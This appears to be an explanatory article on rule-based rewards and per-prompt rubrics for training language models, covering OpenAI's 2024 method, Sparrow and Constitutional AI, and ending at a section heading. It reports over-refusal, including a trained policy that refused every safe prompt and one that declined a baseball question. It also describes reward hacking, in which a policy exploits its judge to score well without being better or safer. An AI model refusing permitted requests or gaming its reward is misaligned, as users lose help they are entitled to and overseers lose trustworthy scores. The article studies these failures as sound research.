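# Rule-based rewards and prompt-specific rubrics for training language models

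## Scoring a model's answers against written principles

Rule-based rewards and prompt-specific rubrics are two methods for training language models on written criteria. A second language model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion. A formula turns the verdicts into a score, and training pushes the first model towards answers with higher scores. In rule-based rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, the criteria come from one fixed list. A prompt-specific rubric is a set of weighted criteria written for one prompt, usually by another language model but sometimes by a person.

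Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt and receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the policy produces answers that earn high scores, which may not be the answers the developers intended.

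A program can score some answers, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result or by running code against tests. Most requests to a chatbot can't be scored this way. About 57% of the prompts OpenAI collected from its customers in the early 2020s were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, whose quality a program can't judge.

### Human feedback and the single score

The standard workaround is to learn the score from people, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that others copied. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used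 the second model's predictions as the score for training the first model further.

The second model is the reward model. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only the gaps carry information: add the same constant to every score and the predictions stay as they were. A reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

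The recipe worked. Contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Research on rubrics often uses one of three algorithms for the last step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples answers, predicts their reward with an extra network, and makes answers that score above the prediction more likely. A clipping rule stops pushing a probability once it has moved far enough. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network, samples several answers to the same prompt, and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with the starting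 model as the baseline. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples.

GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If every sampled answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so the policy learns nothing from it.

A reward model scores an answer without showing the reasons for the score. If it gives one answer 1.4 and another 0.9, the difference might come from accuracy, tone or length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting quirks. Inspecting the training data does not help much either. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI* that human-feedback training typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that even when developers publish these labels, no one can feasibly summarise their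 combined effect.

A single score is as hard to correct as it is to interpret. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give an example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Developers could not delete that preference directly from the reward model. The usual fix is to relabel the data or collect more, and this work must be repeated whenever the safety guidelines change.

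The original recipe also has a less obvious problem. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. That choice is defensible, and the paper is open about it, but the reward model learned a trade-off between helpfulness and harm that nobody could later adjust separately. The contractors also answered separate yes/no questions about each output, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Those answers were used in the evaluation, while the reward remained a single number.

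### Rules with human labels, principles with AI labels

The obvious remedy is to include such questions in the reward. A developer can then check the verdict on each criterion, find any that are wrong, and reword that criterion. Two projects from 2022 tried versions of this.

DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow to follow 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed participants one rule at a time, asked them to try to get the model to break it, and then asked whether it had. They used these labels to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that a given dialogue breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, they averaged the scores on all the rules and added the result to an ordinary preference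 score.

They also tested whether the splitting helped. Participants held 1,078 conversations, about half of them aimed at a specific rule and half at a single general rule against harmful statements, and other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules. Agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests that people agree more about narrow questions, though their agreement was still far from perfect.

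A classifier that took the rule as an input also beat a general safety classifier, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random non-violation. The researchers built and trained the two classifiers differently, so access to the rule may not explain the whole difference. Specific rules also leave gaps, since at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms that none of the specific rules covered.

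Sparrow still needed people to label rule violations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labellers with a language model for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles. In the second, a feedback model received a prompt, two answers and one principle, and chose between the answers. One principle begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The researchers trained one preference model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the policy.

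The researchers deliberately drew the principle for each comparison at random, so a principle about one kind of harm could be paired with a prompt about something else. They reported that this made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. The written principles are no longer used once reinforcement learning begins, and the policy is again trained on a single score from the preference model.

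Mu and colleagues objected that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the feedback model a great deal of discretion over what harm is, whereas a company running a chatbot needs to decide which prompts the model should refuse and in what style. They also suggested that turning the rules into comparison data for a reward model may lose part of what the rules specified, which is plausible, though they did not measure the loss. OpenAI's own rules therefore cover details such as whether a refusal contains a short apology, and the judge's verdicts enter the reward directly.

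They kept the questions small because, in their experience, language models classify more accurately when the task is specific, such as spotting an apology, than when they must rate an answer against a whole policy at once. This does not hold everywhere. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a result on judging whether an answer is complete. For that task, a judge that sees a detailed rubric and gives one overall verdict can beat a judge that ticks items off separately, because checking item by item makes it harder to notice what is missing from the whole.

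### Three choices inside one formula

All of these schemes fit a common form. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $s_i(x,y)$ be the score on criterion $i$, often 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Let $w_i(x)$ be the weight of that criterion for that prompt. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = A\big(\{w_i(x),\, s_i(x,y)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big),$$

where $A$ is the aggregation, the rule that turns many scores into one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use nearly the same notation. They start from a plain weighted sum and then allow other aggregation functions.

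Gunjal and colleagues use the most common version, a weighted sum divided by the total weight:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. It has almost no effect under GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers anyway. A program that checks an arithmetic answer is the special case with one criterion and a weight of 1.

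The formula depends on three separate decisions. Relevance is whether a criterion counts for a given prompt; an irrelevant criterion has $w_i(x)=0$. Weight is how much a relevant criterion counts. Aggregation is how the scores combine.

Sparrow's training reward scores every turn against every rule and averages the scores with equal weight. It includes rules that are irrelevant to the question, so an answer about astronauts is rewarded partly for not offering financial advice.

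A rubric's weights can be numbers or labels. Lambert reprints a rubric with labels for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Including exactly five distinct artefacts is tagged "Hard Rule", and being clear and well organised is tagged "Principle". These tags rank the criteria, but someone must still decide how missing a hard rule affects the total score.

The method of combining rule scores affects how much a single low score counts, though it is easy to overlook. Sparrow used an ordinary average in training and a geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores, when the finished system chose among several candidate answers. If an answer scores 1 on 22 of 23 rules and 0.01 on the last, the ordinary average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82, so the geometric mean penalizes the low score much more.

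A sum can also give the same reward to quite different patterns of verdicts. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, an answer that meets only the heaviest criterion ties with an answer that meets only the other two. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They replace the sum with a statistical model of the kind examiners use to infer ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. With a small policy, their method scored 1.7 points above GRPO across four sets of test prompts. This modest gain indicates that the way verdicts are combined has some effect.

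The judge can also decide how much each criterion counts. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids tuning weights by hand, but nobody can inspect the weights afterwards, which brings back some of the opacity that the criteria were supposed to remove.

An everyday prompt shows how much each decision matters. A user with a cold asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a supermarket cold medicine. Suppose there are three criteria: the answer tells the user to check whether the medicine already contains ibuprofen or a similar painkiller, it is short, and it expresses sympathy. The policy produces two answers. The first reads, in effect, "Yes, that's fine, feel better soon", which is short and sympathetic but omits the check. The second explains the check properly but is long and expresses no sympathy.

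| How the reward works | Short, kind answer | Long, careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria, equal weights, average | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sympathy no longer counts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The check has weight 3, brevity weight 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Same weights, but zero if the check is missing | 0 | 3/4 |

The scoring in the first row trains the policy towards the worse answer, although each of the three criteria is reasonable on its own. Removing a criterion that is irrelevant here produces a tie, and changing the weights puts the careful answer ahead. The last row changes only how the scores are combined, so that an answer that omits the check gets no reward, however brief it is.

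None of these settings is right in every situation. If the user adds that the label lists only paracetamol, telling them to check it is pointless. If the user is frightened and writing from a hospital waiting room, sympathy probably should count after all. It therefore matters whether a method can adjust only which criteria apply to a situation or also how much each one counts against the others. Knowing whether a method writes a new rubric for every prompt or uses a fixed list doesn't settle this, because the new criteria may all carry the same few stock weights, and developers can turn individual items in a fixed list on or off.

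Criteria that rank ordinary answers sensibly can still fail once a policy has been optimised against them for long enough. The table ranks two existing answers, whereas a policy in training produces thousands of new ones and learns to favour whatever scores well. It could learn to mention the label in a stock phrase that earns a high score from the judge but helps no one. This would be an instance of reward hacking, in which the measured score rises while the quality of the answers stays flat or falls.

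## OpenAI's rule-based rewards, with fixed propositions and fitted weights

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, people choose which criteria apply to each kind of request, a small optimisation fits the weight of each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum. Mu and colleagues built the method on top of a chatbot pipeline that already handled ordinary requests. The pipeline's reward model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests. On prompts that call for a refusal, its scores did not separate perfect refusals from clumsy ones, or either of these from answers containing the harmful material the user had asked for. To fix this without buying another large batch of human comparisons, the researchers built a second score from written rules and added it to the first.

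### From a safety policy to yes/no propositions

The method starts with a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe. In the experiments, it covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, divided into nine categories. The behaviour policy assigns a response type to each category.

A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A message from someone who wants to end their life calls for a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's distress, encourages them to seek help and declines to provide methods. A request for a story whose main character dies by suicide calls for compliance, and so does a request to translate or classify a hateful text. A model that learns to refuse too readily will also refuse requests like these last ones, because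 they resemble unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues describe their policy as a simplified example and don't address how a company should arrive at a real one.

The experiments used about 6,700 conversations, which a moderation model sorted by response type. People also labelled the same prompts for a comparison run. The human labellers agreed with the automatic label on 96% of the prompts it marked for soft refusal, 90% of those it marked for hard refusal and 85% of those it marked for compliance. The 85% figure is a bit worrying because the label determines which rules the reward applies. If the moderation model marks a dangerous request as harmless, the reward favours answering it, although a separate check for disallowed content still counts against the answer.

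The rules use 21 propositions, each a yes/no statement about an answer. Some concern substance, such as whether the answer contains disallowed content or is complete and accurate. Most concern manner, such as whether the answer insults the user, cites a safety policy, refers to the model in the third person or claims human emotions. The propositions are fixed, but the status of each depends on the response type, as these five examples show.

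| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | required | not used | extra input |
| Encourages professional help | undesired | required | extra input |
| Judges the user | unacceptable | unacceptable | extra input |
| Answers completely and accurately | unacceptable | not used | desired |
| Contains disallowed content | disallowed | disallowed | disallowed |

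An "extra input" has its own weight but isn't used to rank answers. Telling the user to see a professional is required when they have mentioned self-harm but counts as a fault when they have asked for malware.

Rules then rank combinations of verdicts. In a simplified version for hard refusals, an answer that refuses without judging the user is ideal, one that refuses but judges the user is less good, and one that complies is unacceptable. The full scheme has five classes: ideal answers, answers with acceptable behaviour but imperfect style, answers with the wrong behaviour (such as refusing a safe request), answers that don't follow from the conversation, and answers with disallowed content.

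### From verdicts to features

To check a proposition, the judge receives a description of the policies, a few worked examples, and an instruction to reply with only "yes" or "no". The researchers convert the probabilities the judge assigns to these two words into a probability that the proposition is true, so a doubtful case can score 0.6 and a clear one 0.99. Each score is a feature, written $\phi_i(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and serves as the criterion score $s_i(x,y)$ in the general formula.

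The researchers used a judge model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. Both the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions had a large effect on the results. To tune that wording, the researchers generated 518 answers covering the propositions (268 for compliance, 132 for hard refusal and 118 for soft refusal), labelled every relevant proposition by hand, and reworked the instructions until the judge rarely made mistakes. These answers are the only human-labelled safety data the method needs.

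The largest judge matched the human labels 93.6% of the time on average. It did best on threatening language (99.6%) and worst on whether an answer fully complies with the request (82.9%). These figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because they come from the same answers that guided the tuning. The pattern is still informative, since judging whether an answer is complete and accurate requires knowledge of the subject that is mostly unnecessary for spotting a threat.

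The five classes supply five more features. For each class $k$, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the conditions that define it and then divide by the total over all classes:

$$\phi_k(x,y)=\frac{\prod_{j\in C_k}p_j(x,y)}{\sum_{l=1}^{5}\prod_{j\in C_l}p_j(x,y)}.$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of conditions for class $k$, and $p_j$ is the probability that condition $j$ holds. If a class requires a proposition to be false, $p_j$ is one minus the judge's probability that the proposition is true.

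The simplified three-class scheme for hard refusals shows the effect. Suppose the judge assigns 0.95 to "refuses", 0.10 to "judges the user" and 0.02 to "complies" (all invented numbers). The product for "ideal" is $0.95\times0.90\times0.98=0.838$. For "less good" it is $0.95\times0.10\times0.98=0.093$, and for "unacceptable" it is 0.02. Dividing each by their total gives 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. If "judges the user" rises to 0.90 and the other two stay the same, the first two classes swap values, so "less good" gets 0.88 and "ideal" gets 0.10. A single failed condition makes the ideal class unlikely, so the product works like a soft "and".

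The multiplication treats the judge's verdicts as independent, but they aren't, because an answer that refuses is unlikely also to comply. Dividing by the total only partly corrects this. The class features don't have to be perfect, though, because the sum also includes the individual propositions. Adding the five classes to the relevant propositions gives 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

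### Fitting the weights

The total reward is the old reward model's score plus a weighted sum of the features:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The weights $w_i$ can be negative, as the weight for a feature such as "contains disallowed content" should be. Fitting the weights requires examples of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Mu and colleagues generated four per prompt. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the set contained a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as moralising or changing the subject, and one answer with the disallowed content. They instructed the helpful-only model to write each kind, used the judge, the moderation model and other filters to check for the intended traits, and tried again if any were missing. They also trained the policy to imitate the perfect answers before reinforcement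 learning.

This is neat because the rules that define a good answer also produce the data for fitting. It is also slightly circular, since the judge helps select the answers and then supplies the features used to tell them apart. The fit will therefore look cleaner on these answers than on the messier ones a policy produces in training.

The behaviour policy says which answer of each pair is better. Call the better one $y_a$ and the worse one $y_b$. The fit minimises a hinge loss over the set $D$ of ordered pairs:

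$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_a,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the lead is smaller, or the worse answer scores higher, the pair's loss is the number of points the better answer would need to gain to lead by 1. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, as it does when training the reward model.

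Each response type has only about twenty weights, so the fit takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. The researchers used every training prompt, but found that around 300 per category were enough for a low error rate. They also applied weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, and chose the strongest decay that did not raise the error rate on held-out data.

Mu and colleagues never quite state whether each response type gets its own weights, but their paper and OpenAI's code suggest that it does. The paper lists a different set of features for each type. In OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), one run of the fitter learns one weight per named feature and stops with an error if any example has a different set of features from the rest. Each example carries a label for its response type, but the fitting routine doesn't use the label.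 The three lists could be padded to the same length and fitted together, but three separate fits are the much more natural reading. Separate fits would let "contains a short apology" carry one weight for hard refusals and another for compliance.

To illustrate the fit with an invented example, suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the reward model scores a clean refusal at 0.5 and a detailed harmful answer at 2.0. For simplicity, suppose only two features matter, "ideal" and "disallowed". The refusal scores 1 on "ideal" and 0 on "disallowed", while the harmful answer scores 0 on "ideal" and 1 on "disallowed".

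| Weights (ideal, disallowed) | Refusal's total | Harmful answer's total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| +0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| +1.5, −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Weights of plus and minus 0.5 have the right signs but still leave the harmful answer with the higher score. At plus and minus 1.5, the refusal scores 1.5 points higher, more than the margin requires. The loss would already reach zero at 1.25, and weight decay discourages much larger weights. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI's July 2024 announcement of the method, gives this as a design goal. The rules should enforce the safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

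The weights therefore measure how far a particular reward model is from obeying each rule, not how much OpenAI cares about the rule. Suppose another reward model had given the refusal 2.0 and the harmful answer 0.5. The loss would be zero without any rules, so the fit would leave both weights at zero, even though OpenAI's policy on harmful answers hadn't changed. If the reward model's scores were instead ten times as large, with the refusal at 5 and the harmful answer at 20, the weights of 1.5 would leave the harmful answer 12 points ahead. Anyone who retrains the reward model needs to refit the weights, which takes little compute, and weights published for one reward model mean very little for another.

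Before running reinforcement learning, the researchers tested the combined reward on held-out sets of four answers. It ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. If these error rates are too high, developers can reword the judge's instructions, add features or replace the linear sum with a more complicated function, then fit the reward again.

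### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues used PPO to train three policies, each about the size of GPT-4 but trained on a much reduced data mix. The first used only helpfulness data, the second added human safety data, and the third used the rule-based reward. The safety annotators had several months' practice with similar prompts and rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7. Because results fluctuate after reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores of five checkpoints near the end of each run.

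Researchers on the team then labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them. They labelled 283 of the prompts as safe to answer and 70 as requiring a hard refusal. The main measure is the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the share of answers free of disallowed content and the share of safe prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe prompts not refused | F1, human labels | F1, automated |
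|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The policy trained with rules clearly outperforms the one trained on human safety data, entirely because it refuses less. In one sample, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game. The policy trained on human safety data apologises and declines, while the one trained with rules discusses baseball.

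The lead over the helpful-only model is much less certain, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gap is 2.3 points in the automated evaluation, which uses a larger set of internal prompts.

The safety column also makes every model look safer than it is, because it includes answers to the 283 harmless prompts, where disallowed content should hardly ever come up. The helpful-only model, which had no safety training, scored 93.6%. But if all the harmful answers came from the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, that model failed on roughly a third of them and the rule-trained model on about one in seven.

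Two public sets of prompts avoid this mixing. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The rule-trained model avoided refusing 99.5% of 198 such requests, as did the helpful-only model, compared with 95.5% for the model trained on human safety data. To measure safety, the researchers took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, sampled five answers to each and ran three automatic graders. The figures are the percentage of answers that each grader classified as safe.

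| Grader | Helpfulness only | Human safety data | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's own propositions | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 85.7 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

The rule-based reward removes most unsafe answers, but human safety data removes more according to every grader. Even by Llama Guard's grading, the rule-trained model fails about four times as often (4.8% against 1.2%), so Mu and colleagues seem generous in calling the safety of the two methods comparable. Neither model is better at both safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals. The rule-based reward scores higher on F1 because F1 treats an unnecessary refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad, so a developer who worries mainly about rare, serious harm could prefer the human data.

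The first row of this table and the automated F1 scores above use the same propositions that supplied the training reward. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors could therefore score well without being any safer. The researchers acknowledge this overlap. They evaluated on fresh prompts, converted the judge's probabilities to yes/no verdicts and left out the fitted weights, but these steps don't remove errors the judge makes in both training and evaluation. The moderation model isn't a fully independent check either, because it helped select the training data.

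When graded by Llama Guard, which comes from another company, the gain from rule-based rewards over the helpful-only model shrinks from 27 points to 10. The gain from human safety data also shrinks, from 30 points to 13, even though that policy never trained on the propositions. Most of the shrinkage therefore probably reflects a more lenient grader rather than a policy that has learned to fool its own grader. The blind human labels support this reading, although the labellers worked on the project.

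Safety training had little effect on general ability. The three models scored within about two points of one another on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The rule-trained model's largest drop relative to the helpful-only model was 1.5 points, on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

### The human-data run that refused everything

In the comparison with human data, the first policy trained on the annotators' ratings refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the failure to an imbalance in the ratings. They had asked for diverse answers to each prompt but had not said how many of the answers to safe prompts should be refusals. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal rated as bad, and across the data, refusals rated as good outnumbered refusals rated as bad by three to one. The reward model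 gave refusals of safe prompts nearly the same score as helpful answers, even though the safety ratings made up only 1% of its training data.

The researchers repaired it by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then training again. All the human-data results above come from the repaired version.

This episode is good evidence for one advantage of scoring rules directly. A rule against refusing safe requests applies every time the policy refuses one in training, whatever examples people collected beforehand. A mistake in a rule also takes minutes to correct, whereas the researchers discovered the gap in the ratings only after a complete training run. But the episode also weakens the main comparison. The human-data baseline had one known flaw, which was corrected once, and it still refuses too much. A second correction might have narrowed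 the difference further, so the 91.7 is better read as the score of this dataset than as the best that human safety data can do.

### Repairing other reward models, and a table with swapped headings

The remaining experiments used a medium-sized policy, trained with about 0.5% of the large one's computing power. Their raw numbers sit in an appendix table whose headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be the wrong way round in most rows. According to the text, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data cut unnecessary refusals by 16%. The only change of that size, from 75.3 to 91.7, stands in the column headed as safety. The text also describes tenfold hand-set weights as about as safe as human data, which fits only if their 98.6 is a safety score. With those two headings exchanged, the main runs look like this, in percentages except for F1:

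| Reward in training | Refusals in ideal style | Free of disallowed content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | 84.9 | 95.6 | 89.9 |
| Human safety data | 93.8 | 99.3 | 75.3 | 85.7 |
| Human safety data, cut to 518 answers | 1.2 | 94.9 | 71.5 | 81.5 |
| Helpfulness + fitted rules | 76.7 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Human safety data + fitted rules | 83.5 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 93.9 |
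| Helpfulness + unit hand-set weights | 2.9 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Helpfulness + tenfold hand-set weights | 67.5 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

The F1 scores are the same either way, because the harmonic mean doesn't care about order.

Adding rules to the over-refusing reward model therefore worked, but it lowered safety by three points and refusal style by ten. Because the weights are fitted to each reward model, the same propositions could push one model towards refusing more and another towards refusing less.

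The researchers tried the same repair on a reward model trained with outdated safety data, and report that it improved safety and reduced over-refusal by 10%. This matches the table only if its headings are read as printed, with safe prompts not refused rising from 80.1% to 90.8% and answers free of disallowed content from 96.8% to 97.9%. The values in these rows seem to have been entered in a different order from the rest of the table. The share of refusals in the ideal style, which this would not affect, rose from zero to 75.2%.

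The run with only 518 human-rated answers tests whether the rules make better use of scarce human labels, since the judge's instructions also needed 518. Mu and colleagues describe the run as slightly worse than the fitted rules on both safety and over-refusal. In the corrected table, it matched the fitted rules on safety but was 22 points worse at answering safe prompts, which favours the rules more strongly than the researchers claimed. They treat the comparison as rough because different people labelled the two sets.

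### Fitted weights against hand-set ones

To test whether fitting the weights worked better than a sensible guess, Mu and colleagues gave the five classes evenly spaced weights: 1 for ideal answers, 1/3 for acceptable ones with imperfect style, −1/3 for answers with the wrong behaviour or no logical connection to the conversation, and −1 for disallowed content. They trained one policy with these unit weights and another with the same weights multiplied by ten.

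The two sets of hand-set weights scored nearly as well on F1 as the fitted weights, at 93.1 and 92.9 against 94.1. The standard errors were just under 1, so the differences may be noise. Both hand-set versions were safer than the fitted one but refused more safe prompts. The tenfold weights came close to human data on safety (98.6% against 99.3%) and answered 12 percentage points more of the safe prompts. Some developers would prefer this result to the others.

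With unit weights, only 2.9% of the policy's refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for the fitted weights and 67.5% for the unit weights multiplied by ten. This is probably because unit weights are too small relative to the reward model's scores. They give an ideal refusal only two-thirds of a point more than one that cites a safety policy, which the full scheme treats as imperfect style, and 1.3 points more than one that judges the user, which the full scheme treats as wrong behaviour. The reward model could easily score a flawed refusal higher by more than that. Multiplying the weights by ten widens the gaps to 6.7 and 13.3 points, which is probably enough to outweigh the reward model in most of these cases. But the rules then also outweigh the reward model where its scores are useful, which may be why the policy refused more safe prompts. Fitting the weights with the hinge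 loss produces an intermediate scale automatically.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of fitting, because the hand-set weights covered only the five classes, whereas the fitted version could also weight every individual proposition. Some of the fitted version's advantage in style may come from these additional features. The paper has no fitted run restricted to the five classes, which would have separated the two effects.

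Other variations suggest that the reward and the supply of training prompts both strongly affect the results. Training the model to imitate the perfect answers before reinforcement learning brought the rate of ideal-style refusals to 56.2%. Continuing with the helpfulness reward alone then reduced it to zero, so a policy can evidently lose a learned refusal style if the reward doesn't maintain it. Skipping the imitation stage but keeping the rules gave 61.7%, with more unnecessary refusals than the full method. Dropping the reward model's score on safety-related prompts, so that only the rules judged them, had little effect. Safety stayed at about 94%, and the share of safe prompts answered fell from 93.7% to 91.3%.

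Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe ones shifted the policy's balance between harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. Soft refusals were poor in style when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe ones. Raising their number to match the safe prompts improved the style without worsening the other safety metrics. These changes left the rule weights alone, so a developer who finds that a rule has too little effect may need more prompts where it applies rather than a larger weight. The size of the judge also affects over-refusal and style.

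### Where the method applies

Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour that breaks down into explicit propositions that are easy to judge. Refusals suit this unusually well because good ones are short and follow nearly the same pattern. The researchers give essay writing as an example of a task where explicit rules would be hard to define. For essays, they suggest using rules for narrow instructions, such as avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human preferences to score overall coherence. Their compliance prompts already work roughly this way, with rules that penalise refusals and a reward model that ranks the actual answers.

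They also warn that replacing human judgement with a language model's reduces oversight and may amplify the judge's biases. Because the judge grades every answer in training, a consistent mistake on one proposition would affect the policy far more than one careless annotator could.

The method is affordable outside a large company. Mu and colleagues estimate that all the steps for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take at most five days on 16 GPUs.

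### Use in OpenAI's products

OpenAI was using a version of the method well before the 2024 paper. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) lists rule-based reward models among the main tools for getting GPT-4 to refuse appropriately. In that version, the judge sorted each answer into one of four groups: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, or a safe answer that does not refuse. OpenAI was already computing weights to overcome unwanted preferences in the reward model. In July 2024, OpenAI said that rule-based rewards had been part of its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for the smaller GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to use them in future models. It did not say how many rules its products use or how those rules are weighted, and the simplified policy in the 2024 paper's experiments gives little idea of either.

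By August 2025 OpenAI was describing a different reward, used in the safety training for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on the rule-based rewards paper, set it out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One model scores how fully an answer complies with the safety policy, from 0 to 1, another scores how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

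Yuan and colleagues' argument for the change also counts against fixing the response type from the prompt. They gave OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse or comply according to the request, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the blunter one. A reward that chooses its rules by the category of the request has the same weakness, because the choice depends on how the request looks. Yuan and colleagues score the content of the answer instead, so a partial answer that stays at a safe level of detail can receive a high reward.

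They present the new method as a development of deliberative alignment, the technique OpenAI used for o1 and o3, in which a model learns to reason over the text of the safety policy before it answers. OpenAI may still use rule-based rewards, since a company can combine several rewards in training one model. But the newer method makes the July 2024 statement of intent weak evidence of how OpenAI trains its models now.

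## Rubrics and checklists written for each prompt

Good refusals are similar enough to grade with a fixed list of propositions, but good answers to medical questions vary more. One question in a public training set describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A general list can include "the answer is accurate" but not the right dose for this man, so the judge has to supply the dose itself.

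Two methods from 2025 use a language model to write new criteria for every prompt. In Rubrics as Rewards, the model derives them mainly from a reference answer. In Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, it derives them from the shortcomings of other answers to the same prompt.

### Criteria drawn from a reference answer

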